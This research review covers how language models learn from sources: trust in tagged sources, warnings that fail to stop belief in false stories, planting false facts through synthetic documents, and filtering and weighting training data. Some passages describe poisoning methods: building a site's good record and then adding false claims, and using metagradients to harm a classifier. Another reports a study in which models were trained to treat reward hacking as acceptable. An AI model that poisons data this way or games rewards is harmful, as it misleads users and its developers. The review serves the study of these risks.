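The model here retains something closer to when it saw a set than to where the set came from. Retraining on an old set made that set look like the newest, and training longer on a set also made it look newer. But a similar record of sources would help a model reassess what it had learned from a source that turned out to be unreliable. The failed probe in the earlier experiment suggests that models may not keep such a record unless the wording of the training text makes them practise doing so.

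Another possible description is that the model just learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related interpretation, in which the model infers how reliable a source is from evidence spread across its training data. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither explains why training on a sentence that means "qwe isn't Curie" should change the model less. A model could interpret the tag correctly while reading a document and still learn a link between qwe and Curie.

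### A marker for useful text

Markers can also make a large difference when the problem is worthless text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how much of the information the models had stored. One eighth of the training text was useful, and each useful fact appeared at least 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people. In some tests, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful document.

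The table shows roughly how much useful knowledge the models stored, compared with a model trained on each useful fact 100 times and on no junk.

| Training data | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 100% |
| With junk | 100 | 5% |
| With junk | 300 | 33% |
| With junk | 600 | 67% |
| With junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| With junk, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
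| With junk, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

Junk reduced what the models learned from the useful text by a factor of up to 20, even though they saw that text just as often. With the marker, the reduction was only a factor of two. No one told the models what the marker meant, so they must have worked out from the data to learn more from documents that carried it. Marking the junk instead also worked, but would be hard in practice because junk comes from so many sites.

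In this experiment, the "useful" biographies were as fictional as the junk and differed only in that their facts came up again. A typical person in the junk appeared less than once on average, so the models gained nothing by remembering them. When the junk instead consisted of many variations on the lives of 1,000 people, it did no harm. The marker therefore helped the models find text that would help them predict other text, whether or not it was true. By that standard, a conspiracy site that repeats its claims on thousands of pages could look more useful than an archive of accurate but obscure records.

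Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could serve as markers, letting a model learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment had only one marker and two clearly different kinds of text, whereas the web has millions of sites of mixed quality.

### Does it happen with realistic text?

Li and colleagues ran a further test with their conflicting biographies of invented people, this time attributing them to made-up newspapers, which resemble real sources more than random tags do. Each of the conflicting biographies began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper. For some of the people, extra biographies without a source supported one newspaper's version more often than the other's. The model then had to choose between the newspapers' versions for people who had no extra biographies.

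When both newspapers had equal support, the model chose each version about half the time. As support became more uneven, it more often favoured the newspaper that agreed with the majority. It also learned this preference in a test with a less obvious cue, where all the biographies named the same newspaper and only those with a volume number below 1,000 agreed with the majority. The model had to compare numbers to tell the two groups apart. The preference developed gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

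The model's internal activity grouped together newspapers with similar records when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography, but not when it came at the end. Like the experiments on word order, this suggests that a model learns more readily from a byline at the top of a page than from a publisher's name at the bottom.

Slocum and colleagues found much less influence from apparent credibility when they planted false facts with synthetic documents. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent, and the model came to believe the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one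 another and stated the false fact directly.

These findings are compatible with implicit meta-learning. The planted documents all supported the same claim, whereas Li and colleagues tested choices between conflicting ones. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents per fact, although belief usually emerged with 2,000 to 10,000. A less credible source might slow learning at first but make no visible difference after so much repetition. Their result does mean we can't expect respectable names alone to control what a model learns from a large, consistent body of text.

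The evidence from ordinary web pages is indirect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models learn faster when developers put web addresses or detailed quality scores in front of pretraining documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained on documents labelled by source and subject. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that web addresses may help a model learn to prioritise useful sources, which would be implicit meta-learning, or may just help it group documents without learning which groups are better.

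The effect may be weaker in real pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 20 passes through a small dataset, in which every definition had a clear tag and every alias in the main comparison had several questions to check it against. On the web, the same source may be right about one subject and wrong about another, and most of its claims may have nothing nearby to confirm or contradict them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models often don't see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject. To detect a contradiction, a model must therefore rely on what it has already learned, which it can't cleanly trace back to a source. But pretraining uses far more data and larger models, and the effect grew with model size in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments.

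### Trusting the majority

In all these experiments, the model could learn only how well a source agreed with its other training data, not whether the source was actually reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore make a bad source look reliable, either by accident or on purpose. Common social biases could have the same effect.

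Suppose most of the text in a corpus is right on 90 of 100 topics but repeats a popular myth on the other 10. A careful source that is right on all 100 agrees with the majority on only 90, while a source that just repeats popular opinion agrees on all 100. A model that judged sources by how often they agreed with the majority would rank the popular source above the careful one, and would tend to believe the popular source when the two disagreed about something new.

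Checking whether sources agree would still expose a site that makes up its own stories, but not an error that many sources share, such as the single false rule in Krestnikov's experiments. Implicit meta-learning could make shared errors more harmful. A shared myth already affects what the model learns about one topic, but implicit meta-learning could also lead the model to give less weight to the sources that correct the myth, which would affect what it learns from them about other topics.

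Someone could also publish accurate, widely confirmed material on a site for years to build a good record, and then add a few false claims. The experiment with 95% reliable tags suggests that a model might absorb those claims even if other documents contradicted them, though nobody has shown this with real sites.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues are also concerned that if a model internalises text that seems reliable, it may absorb accurate descriptions of how developers train and test models like it, even when this doesn't help it in training. They suggest this could be a reason to remove some material from training data, including information about how developers evaluate and monitor models.

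They also think that teaching a model which sources are reliable could help developers counter misinformation. In their experiment, the model learned to trust the reliable tag from thousands of questions whose answers agreed with the tagged text. Developers would need similar evidence for a real source, and it would have to cover the subjects on which the source is right and most other text is wrong.

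## Does labelling a text as false stop a model from believing it?

A model trained on a false story with a warning attached usually comes to believe the story anyway, an effect that Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named in *Negation Neglect*. This happens even though models already know what "this is false" means. That knowledge makes a plain-English warning look easier to use than the meaningless tags studied by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who needed thousands of questions and answers to teach a model that one tag was more reliable than another.

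### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 varied documents that treated it as true, such as Reddit threads arguing over the £4 million Sheeran had supposedly spent on a training facility. They then began and ended every document with several sentences warning that its content was false. One of these warnings, reproduced in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), says that the document "does not correspond to reality".

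The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, including some meant to detect whether it was only repeating its training text. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true, averaged over the six claims.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
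| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief was similar when the researchers also put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 showed the same effect.

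Other labels failed too. Mayne and colleagues tried four, including one that called the story fiction and one that gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, belief rose from 12% to above 97% with every label. A careful reader of a document with the 3% label would doubt the claim.

Correcting the story worked better than only rejecting it. When the documents also explained what had really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate was 39.9%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best, reducing belief to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

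A likely reason is that the model trains to predict every sentence in a document, even those that other sentences mark as false. A document with a warning still trains the model to produce "Ed Sheeran won", whereas a document stating that he didn't win does not. The claim with the 7% rate supports this explanation. Its documents stated that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The model agreed in open-ended answers but still filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, so that the model read them but did not train to predict them, the rate fell to 1.6%.

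Penman found the same neglect in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. After training on labelled documents, it identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, no better than after training on unlabelled documents.

Models ignore warnings about bad behaviour less than they ignore labels on false claims. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, preceded by a warning that models should not respond like this. One model became about as misaligned as it did without the warning, but others did not. Vladimir Ivanov puts the neglect of warnings in these tests at roughly 20 to 80%, compared with over 90% for labels on false claims.

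*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* raises a related puzzle. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that it may cheat on its tasks, and the model then cheats less once that instruction is gone. This should not work if models ignore such framing. The framing may limit how far a lesson spreads to other situations without stopping the model from learning the specific content it trains on, which is what a question about who won the 100 metres tests.

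### Why training differs from reading

When the same documents were in its prompt, the model rejected the claims in most of its answers, which shows that it could interpret the warnings. Models also make mistakes with negation in prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when "not" is added to a question, models repeat the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. But such mistakes can't explain why the model accepted the claims after training on the documents, yet mostly rejected them when the documents were in its prompt.

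When a document is in the prompt, the model can consult the warning as it writes its answer. After training, only the document's effect on the model's parameters remains. Penman suggests that the warning may have too little influence because it makes up only a small part of the text, but this is hard to reconcile with the failure of warnings placed around every sentence.

Mayne and colleagues argue instead that training is biased toward representing the claim as true, even when other solutions fit the documents just as well. They tested this with the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on documents full of warnings and on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model learned to predict the documents but continued to deny the claim. Its loss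 on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same loss as when the model was trained without the answers.

In the second phase, the researchers removed those answers and continued training on the documents, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. A model can therefore predict the documents equally well without believing them, but ordinary training moves it toward belief. The experiment doesn't explain where this bias comes from, and the researchers call their account partial.

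Penman provides further evidence that a model can store a story as fiction. Penman trained a small added network, called Goggles, to alter the gradients during fine-tuning so that the model would answer like a copy that had been told the story was fictional. With Goggles in place, Qwen3-8B trained on documents with no labels, yet treated the claims as false in 76 to 94% of answers across four sets of tests. So, at least in this small model, labels fail because of how ordinary training handles them.

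### Does this happen in pretraining?

Several readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that if the effect extended to pretraining, models would think Harry Potter was real. One of the researchers replied that the web also has plenty of text plainly describing Harry Potter as a character in books and films. In an unpublished test, half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence that mentioned it, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. Models may therefore learn what is fictional from separate statements about it rather than from labels on the fiction itself.

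Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because publishers often leave the text online with a notice at the top. In some early trials, models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like negation neglect, but the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction and articles about the paper, so the trials can't show whether negation neglect was the cause.

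Another objection is that the experiments trained a model intensively on one claim by adjusting a small set of added parameters, whereas pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters and mixes each document with a huge variety of others. Varying the number of added parameters made little difference, but only a limited range was tested. Ivanov notes that neglect of the repeated warnings was weaker after fewer training steps, and expects later studies to find somewhat smaller effects, as often happens after a striking first result. Negation neglect is well supported for intensive fine-tuning, but nobody has measured it in pretraining.

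Some readers suggested that people do the same, since a long and passionate denial can make them wonder whether there was something to deny. That may be reasonable, but the suspicion should not depend on the denial's grammar. Someone made suspicious by "the following is false: Sheeran won" should be just as suspicious of "Sheeran did not win", but the models treated the two very differently.

### Telling a model to pretend

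Slocum and colleagues had seen a version of this effect in October 2025, in their work on planting false facts. They put a sentence at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also listed which parts were false. In another, they labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". All of these labels weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When they asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false.

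Asking the model to pretend worked much better. In this test, each training conversation opened with an instruction to act as if a false account were true. The instruction included the whole account and labelled it as false. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model did not believe the claims. The same approach worked less well with ordinary documents, where it prevented belief in the most implausible claims but only reduced belief in the others.

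Slocum and colleagues think the instruction made the model play a role, and that training changed that role rather than what the model says as itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction already contained the false account, so the model could predict the replies from its prompt, with less need to store the claims in its parameters. A short follow-up by Mayne and colleagues fits this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left it out of the loss, and trained the model to reply with a complete document. The model did not come to believe the claim, although the setup involved no pretence. However, the list of false parts in Slocum and colleagues' stronger warning also summarised the claims and did little to prevent belief, so having the claims in the context is not always enough.

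### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues used their tests of indirect use, resistance to challenge and internal activity to measure how deeply a model believes a planted claim. They compared four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False but conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
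| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The last kind of claim is the hardest to plant and needs more documents. On most measures, the probability the original model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice test explained about 60% of the variation in how well planting worked. Plausible claims were very stable once planted. Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken them in Qwen3-32B, even when the researchers asked the model to look for contradictions, and the model rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning.

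The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. It usually labelled the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used a model with 20 false and 20 true planted facts, and looked for any signal that set the false ones apart. It detected most of them, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the signal may come from quirks of the documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

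A belief can pass such tests and still fail to guide what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it) as acceptable and useful to developers. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. They then trained it on programming problems it could pass by cheating. Learning to cheat can make a model behave badly in other ways, and the documents should have prevented this by breaking the link between cheating and bad conduct. Instead, the model became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

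Similar documents did steer later training when they created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that planted documents can add an association more reliably than they can override an old one. The planted claim was about what is acceptable, not about a fact such as the temperature for baking cakes, so the result may not apply to ordinary factual beliefs. But the result is a reason not to treat a good score on the depth tests as proof that a planted belief works like any other.

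### Why a learned tag can work when a warning fails

A random string used as a tag can affect how much a model learns from a document, yet a clear warning hardly does. This is probably because the rest of the training data made the tag useful. In the tag experiments, a model could lower its loss on thousands of questions by treating the tags differently. The documents about Sheeran came with no such questions, and a model that ignores the warnings can predict those documents just as well, as the equal losses of 1.12 in the Vesuvius experiment suggest. No study has compared the two cases directly, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the earlier finding that a tag had no effect when half of its definitions were wrong.

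The two results are also more similar than they seem. The tags had a small effect, and the model partly learned even the definitions tagged as unreliable. Warnings also had a small effect, reducing belief from 92.4% to 88.6%. If a warning makes a model learn slightly less from each document, 10,000 documents may be enough to hide the difference.

Knowing what a label means seems to help only a little. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the stage that taught the model which tag to trust. The model did better on the "is" definitions when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about the person, such as which country they had lived in.

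The Vesuvius experiment is harder to explain this way. Its first phase rewarded the model for denying the claim, but the model soon stopped denying it. In the tag experiments, the difference between the tags carried over to a second stage that had no questions. The number of examples may matter. The tag experiments covered thousands of aliases, enough for the model to learn a general rule, while the Vesuvius model had only one claim to deny and may have learned an isolated exception.

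Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that training on many facts can make a model's beliefs depend on a tag placed before the text. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact, but did not train the model to predict the tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. It did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. At the learning rate they chose, which sets the size of each training step, the model believed a fact only when the tag was present. At two and four times that learning rate, it also began to believe the facts without the tag.

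Their tag specified what the model should believe, whereas a warning specifies whether to believe the document. A closer test would train a model on many different false stories with warnings, and on other documents that describe the same stories as false, then check whether it disbelieved a new story that had only the warning. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results. They think a larger version is still worth trying, because models may have seen too few documents of this kind to learn what the warnings imply.

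## How can developers weight training data, and can the weights be learned?

A warning inside a document does little to stop a model from learning what the document says, but developers can also change how much the model learns from it. They can leave the document out, include it several times, or multiply its training loss by a weight. Currently, they mostly do the first two, judging documents largely by style and by how much they improve test scores. Researchers have also found ways to calculate weights automatically from a small set of trusted examples. In both cases, "good data" means data that helps with some chosen tests or examples, which is only sometimes the most truthful data.

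### How one open model got its data

Ettinger and colleagues describe every step for Olmo 3. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and non-English pages. About 15% of the documents remained.

Next the developers removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents, and then near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, which made up 23% of what was left. This limits the extra weight a claim gains from repetition, though the procedure doesn't catch paraphrases. The developers kept one document from each group of near-copies, the one Common Crawl had collected most recently, which may not be the original.

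They then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose how much of each topic and source to use, they trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters each on different mixtures and tested them. They fitted a formula that predicted the test results from the mixture, then chose the mixture with the best predicted results, while limiting how often any source could repeat. The table compares the data they had with the data they used. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

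| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A token from a mathematical web page counted more than six times as much as one from Wikipedia. This makes sense for a mixture tuned on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, but it doesn't rank sources by reliability, which would probably have put Wikipedia near the top. Wikipedia was used again in midtraining, which included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers made from it.

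The developers also judged new sources for midtraining by their results. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion from the web, and compared its scores with those of a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

A web page's quality level determined how often it appeared in the training data. In the developers' example, they dropped the lowest 40% of pages and used the top 5% seven times, the most they allowed for any page. A limit is necessary because models start to memorise text that is repeated too often. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) repeated data up to 32 times and found that performance declined similarly in every subject area it tested. Training on unfiltered text without repeats worked better than repeating a strictly filtered selection, though a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either. Repetition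 is therefore a blunt way to express trust, because a source that deserves a hundred times the weight of another can't usefully appear a hundred times.

### What a quality classifier recognises

The quality levels came from a classifier, a small program that scores each page by its words. Its developers trained it to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples came from four collections: two consist mostly of text written by AI models, one contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and one comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score therefore means a page is worded like a helpful explanation. A clear, friendly article claiming that vinegar cures cancer could score higher than a correct but terse table of measurements.

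Human annotators have used similar definitions of quality. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), annotators sorted 25,000 web documents into high, medium and low quality. High-quality text had to be grammatical, well written, coherent, complete, useful and free of boilerplate such as menus and notices. Truth was not one of the criteria. A classifier trained on these labels matched the annotators 83% of the time.

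*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested whether such scores track accuracy. It applied the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from news sources with high and low factual reliability, and found no significant difference between their scores (p = 0.085). The test could have missed a small difference, but the filter rated many articles from unreliable sources as high quality. We would expect this if the filter recognises the style of professional news, which unreliable outlets can easily copy.

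Classifiers can also pick up accidental features of their examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good examples were shorter than the ordinary ones, and the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality. The study also found that the pages a classifier keeps do not especially resemble its good examples. Filtering helps mainly because the classifier rejects the worst pages, such as garbled text and lists of keywords. This probably removes some falsehoods, since many scam pages are badly written, but it gives little protection against fluent ones.

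### Would a large enough model need a filter?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that filtering mainly saves computing power. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, filtered it in five different ways, and trained models of different sizes on each version, sometimes for many passes. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The smallest models did better with most of the filters than without one, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter. Even documents with their words in random order helped large models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together.

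The authors project that training on the full archive without a filter would start to beat one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training run so far, so filters will remain useful for some time. The projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion.

These experiments measured how well the models predicted other text, including educational and AI-generated text. They did not measure whether the models believed true things, and the data that harms prediction can be quite different from the data that leads a model to false beliefs. A large model can learn to recognise scrambled text and keep it apart from the rest, but, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge, it can't do this with a false article that looks just like a true one.

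They think such text is rare, and briefly checked this by searching the archive for pages with keywords from exam questions. A small model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 refuted it, compared with 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics. This is reassuring for exam questions with unusual keywords, but it is weak evidence about subjects such as miracle diets, which many non-experts write about.

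### Putting the web address in front

Developers can also leave a document's text unchanged and tell the model where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a version of this method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document begins with a line giving its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model reads the address but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training leaves out the addresses so that the model learns to work without them. Without this last phase, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8% when the model had no address to read.

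After training on 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model with MeCo averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used 33% less data. The gain of one percentage point is small, and the researchers trained each model only once. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, MeCo raised accuracy from 35.2% to 38.5%, but stricter data selection and longer training each raised it to 37.8%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that addresses make a model better at recognising truth.

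The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the finished model. When they put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, in front of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it fell to 53.6%. The model had evidently learned something about what different sites publish. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked, so a suitable name can be enough even when the site has no record. In further tests, the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes or with topics chosen by a model, and concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

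Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with two other kinds of label, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. One was a score from 0 to 5 for how educational a page was, given by a classifier trained on Llama 3's judgements. The other described the page's topic and format. They labelled 90% of the documents and mixed the unlabelled ones in throughout training instead of saving them for the end. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests, with no label in the prompt.

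| Label during training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| MeCo | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Only the addresses helped, and only when the prompt contained examples. With examples, the model matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. Fan and colleagues failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

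One likely reason the quality scores failed is that all the pages came from a collection already selected for educational value, which left little for the scores to distinguish. The scores were also coarse, and *Beyond URLs* found a benefit from more detailed ones. A page's address carries far more information than a number from 0 to 5, because it separates thousands of sites with different subjects and practices. Since the scores measured educational value, even a clear gain would not have shown that the model had learned to prefer accurate text.

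### How to calculate a weight

All the methods so far leave someone to choose the filter, the mixture or the label. The alternative is to treat the weights as unknown numbers and solve for them. The developer first gives each training document a weight:

weighted loss = w₁ × (loss on document 1) + w₂ × (loss on document 2) + …

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. The developer also needs a target set, a small collection of examples on which the model should do well. The best weights are those that give a model trained on the weighted loss the lowest loss on the target set. The developer uses the target set only to judge the weights, not to train the model.

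Learning the weights is one optimisation inside another, because each choice of weights produces a different trained model. Trying every combination is impossible, so researchers calculate a metagradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the trained model's loss on the target set. They then raise the weights whose increase would lower this loss and reduce those whose increase would raise it.

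A model with one parameter is enough to show the calculation. The parameter starts at 0, and the loss on an example is half the squared difference between the parameter and the example's value. Examples from source A have a value of 1, those from source B have a value of −1, and those in the target set have a value of 1. The step size is 0.5.

At 0, the gradient of the loss is −1 for source A and +1 for source B. One training step therefore moves the parameter to:

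new parameter = 0 − 0.5 × (w_A × (−1) + w_B × 1) = 0.5 × (w_A − w_B)

When both weights are 1, the sources cancel out, so the parameter stays at 0 and the target loss is ½ × (0 − 1)² = 0.5.

Now consider a small increase in A's weight. By the formula, the parameter rises by half as much as the weight does. At 0, the target loss falls by 1 for each unit that the parameter rises, so the metagradient for A is −0.5. A higher weight for B moves the parameter the other way, and the metagradient for B is +0.5. A step of size 1 against the metagradients gives:

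- w_A = 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5
- w_B = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

If the model repeats its training step from 0 with these weights, the parameter moves to 0.5 and the target loss falls to ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The procedure raised A's weight because training on A brought the model closer to the target, without any label marking A as reliable.

The metagradient for a single step equals minus the step size times the product of the source's gradient and the target's gradient. The same product appeared in the explanation of how models may come to trust some sources without being designed to, but here the developer measures it and uses it to adjust the data weights.

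### From one parameter to a language model

Real training has thousands of steps, and a document's effect on an early step changes every later one. Computing an exact metagradient requires tracing these effects back from the end of training to the beginning. Saving the model's state after every step would take too much storage, so Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save only a few states and repeat parts of the training to recover the others. If a run of 1,000 steps is divided into ten parts, and each part is divided into ten again until single steps remain, their method needs about as much computation as four training runs and stores a few dozen states instead of 1,000.

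Even an exact metagradient can be useless if a tiny change in the weights makes training go quite differently, because it then does little to predict the effect of a larger change. With standard training methods, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values. They had to redesign the training so that its outcome changed more smoothly with the weights. After that, the method chose better data than earlier techniques for a model that matches images with captions, and for fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model.

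They also used metagradients to attack a model. They altered an image classifier's training data by following the metagradient in the harmful direction, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. An attacker would need to know a lot about how the developer trains the model, so this is harder to do against a commercial language model. Even so, improving the tools for finding helpful data also helps attackers make harmful data.

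Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, applied metagradients to pretraining text. Storing one weight per document would be impractical for billions of documents, so they trained a second, small model to read a text and give it a score. In each batch, the scores turn into weights that add up to 1:

weight of text i = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all the texts in the batch)

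The researchers adjusted the rater using metagradients through two training steps at a time, so that models learning from its weights would do better on held-out text. They then used the rater as a filter. The best share of text to discard ranged from 10% for the cleanest collection to 75% for the messiest. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across different models, collections and tests. At best, it saved 46.6% of the computing needed to reach the same result. That figure accounts for running the rater but not for training it. Training the rater took about 58% as much computing as training a 1-billion-parameter language model, and a developer would have to reuse the rater to make up for that computing.

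The texts with low scores included scanning errors, broken characters, long tables of numbers, private security keys and English in all capitals. A person would reject most of these too, but they are poor training text for reasons unrelated to truth. The rater scored them low because it had learned which documents help a model predict the rest of the training collection. Calian and colleagues took their held-out text from that same collection rather than from a trusted set. If most of the collection repeats a myth, a page that repeats it clearly may help the model more than one that corrects it.

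### Human votes, bots and science questions

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues tested learned weights using a target set that was separate from the training data and more carefully made. They trained reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use these models to train chatbots, so an unreliable vote in the data can indirectly affect what a chatbot says.

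The training data was about 155,000 votes by users of Arena, a platform where people compare answers from different AI models. Most Arena users are anonymous members of the public. The target set had 6,796 pairs of answers to questions in science, mathematics and programming, judged by qualified annotators or, for some mathematics, by checking whether the answers were correct. Another 6,796 pairs were used only for testing.

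Learned weights reduced the test loss by 15%, to 0.578, while the best method that kept or dropped whole examples reached 0.619. The weighted model is still weak, since guessing between two answers gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. At a loss of 0.578, the model typically gives the better answer a probability of about 56%, compared with about 51% without the weights. Arena users' votes are apparently a poor guide to expert judgement in science, and weighting them only partly fixes that.

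Learned weights also helped against deliberately bad data. Adding votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries often worsened the results of ordinary training. Learning the weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the bot votes lost weight as it did so. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash voted in place of people and agreed with the original human votes 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these machine votes to 45,000 human ones made an ordinary reward model worse than using the human votes alone. With learned weights, a model trained on the mixture did better than one trained on either source alone.

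A developer who has trusted examples could train on them or use them as a target set for judging other data. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses and got the best results by splitting the examples, with 250 pairs in the target set and the rest in the training data. A few hundred good examples may therefore be more useful in the target set than as extra training data.

The amount of computation is also manageable, because weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model still helped when the researchers used them to train models with up to 7 billion parameters. They could also replace the separate weights with a formula that calculates each example's weight from a numerical summary of its text, so new examples need no new metagradients. Accuracy fell, however, when they looked ahead only one training step at a time, and they suggest that this shortcut may explain why some earlier attempts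 to learn weights failed.

All seven authors have ties to Arena, which supplied the votes, or to a company called Hiddenweights, so they may gain commercially if the method looks good. The result shows that learned weights can work with noisy judgements. Because most of the comparisons used small models, and reward modelling is a much narrower task than pretraining, the result does not yet show that learned weights can sort web data.

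### When a few examples take all the weight

Learned weights tend to become extreme. In the example with one parameter, more steps would bring the weights to 1.75 and 0.25, then to 1.875 and 0.125, and eventually close to 2 and 0. Giving B almost no weight is fine if B is always wrong, but it is a serious loss if B is sometimes the only source on a subject.

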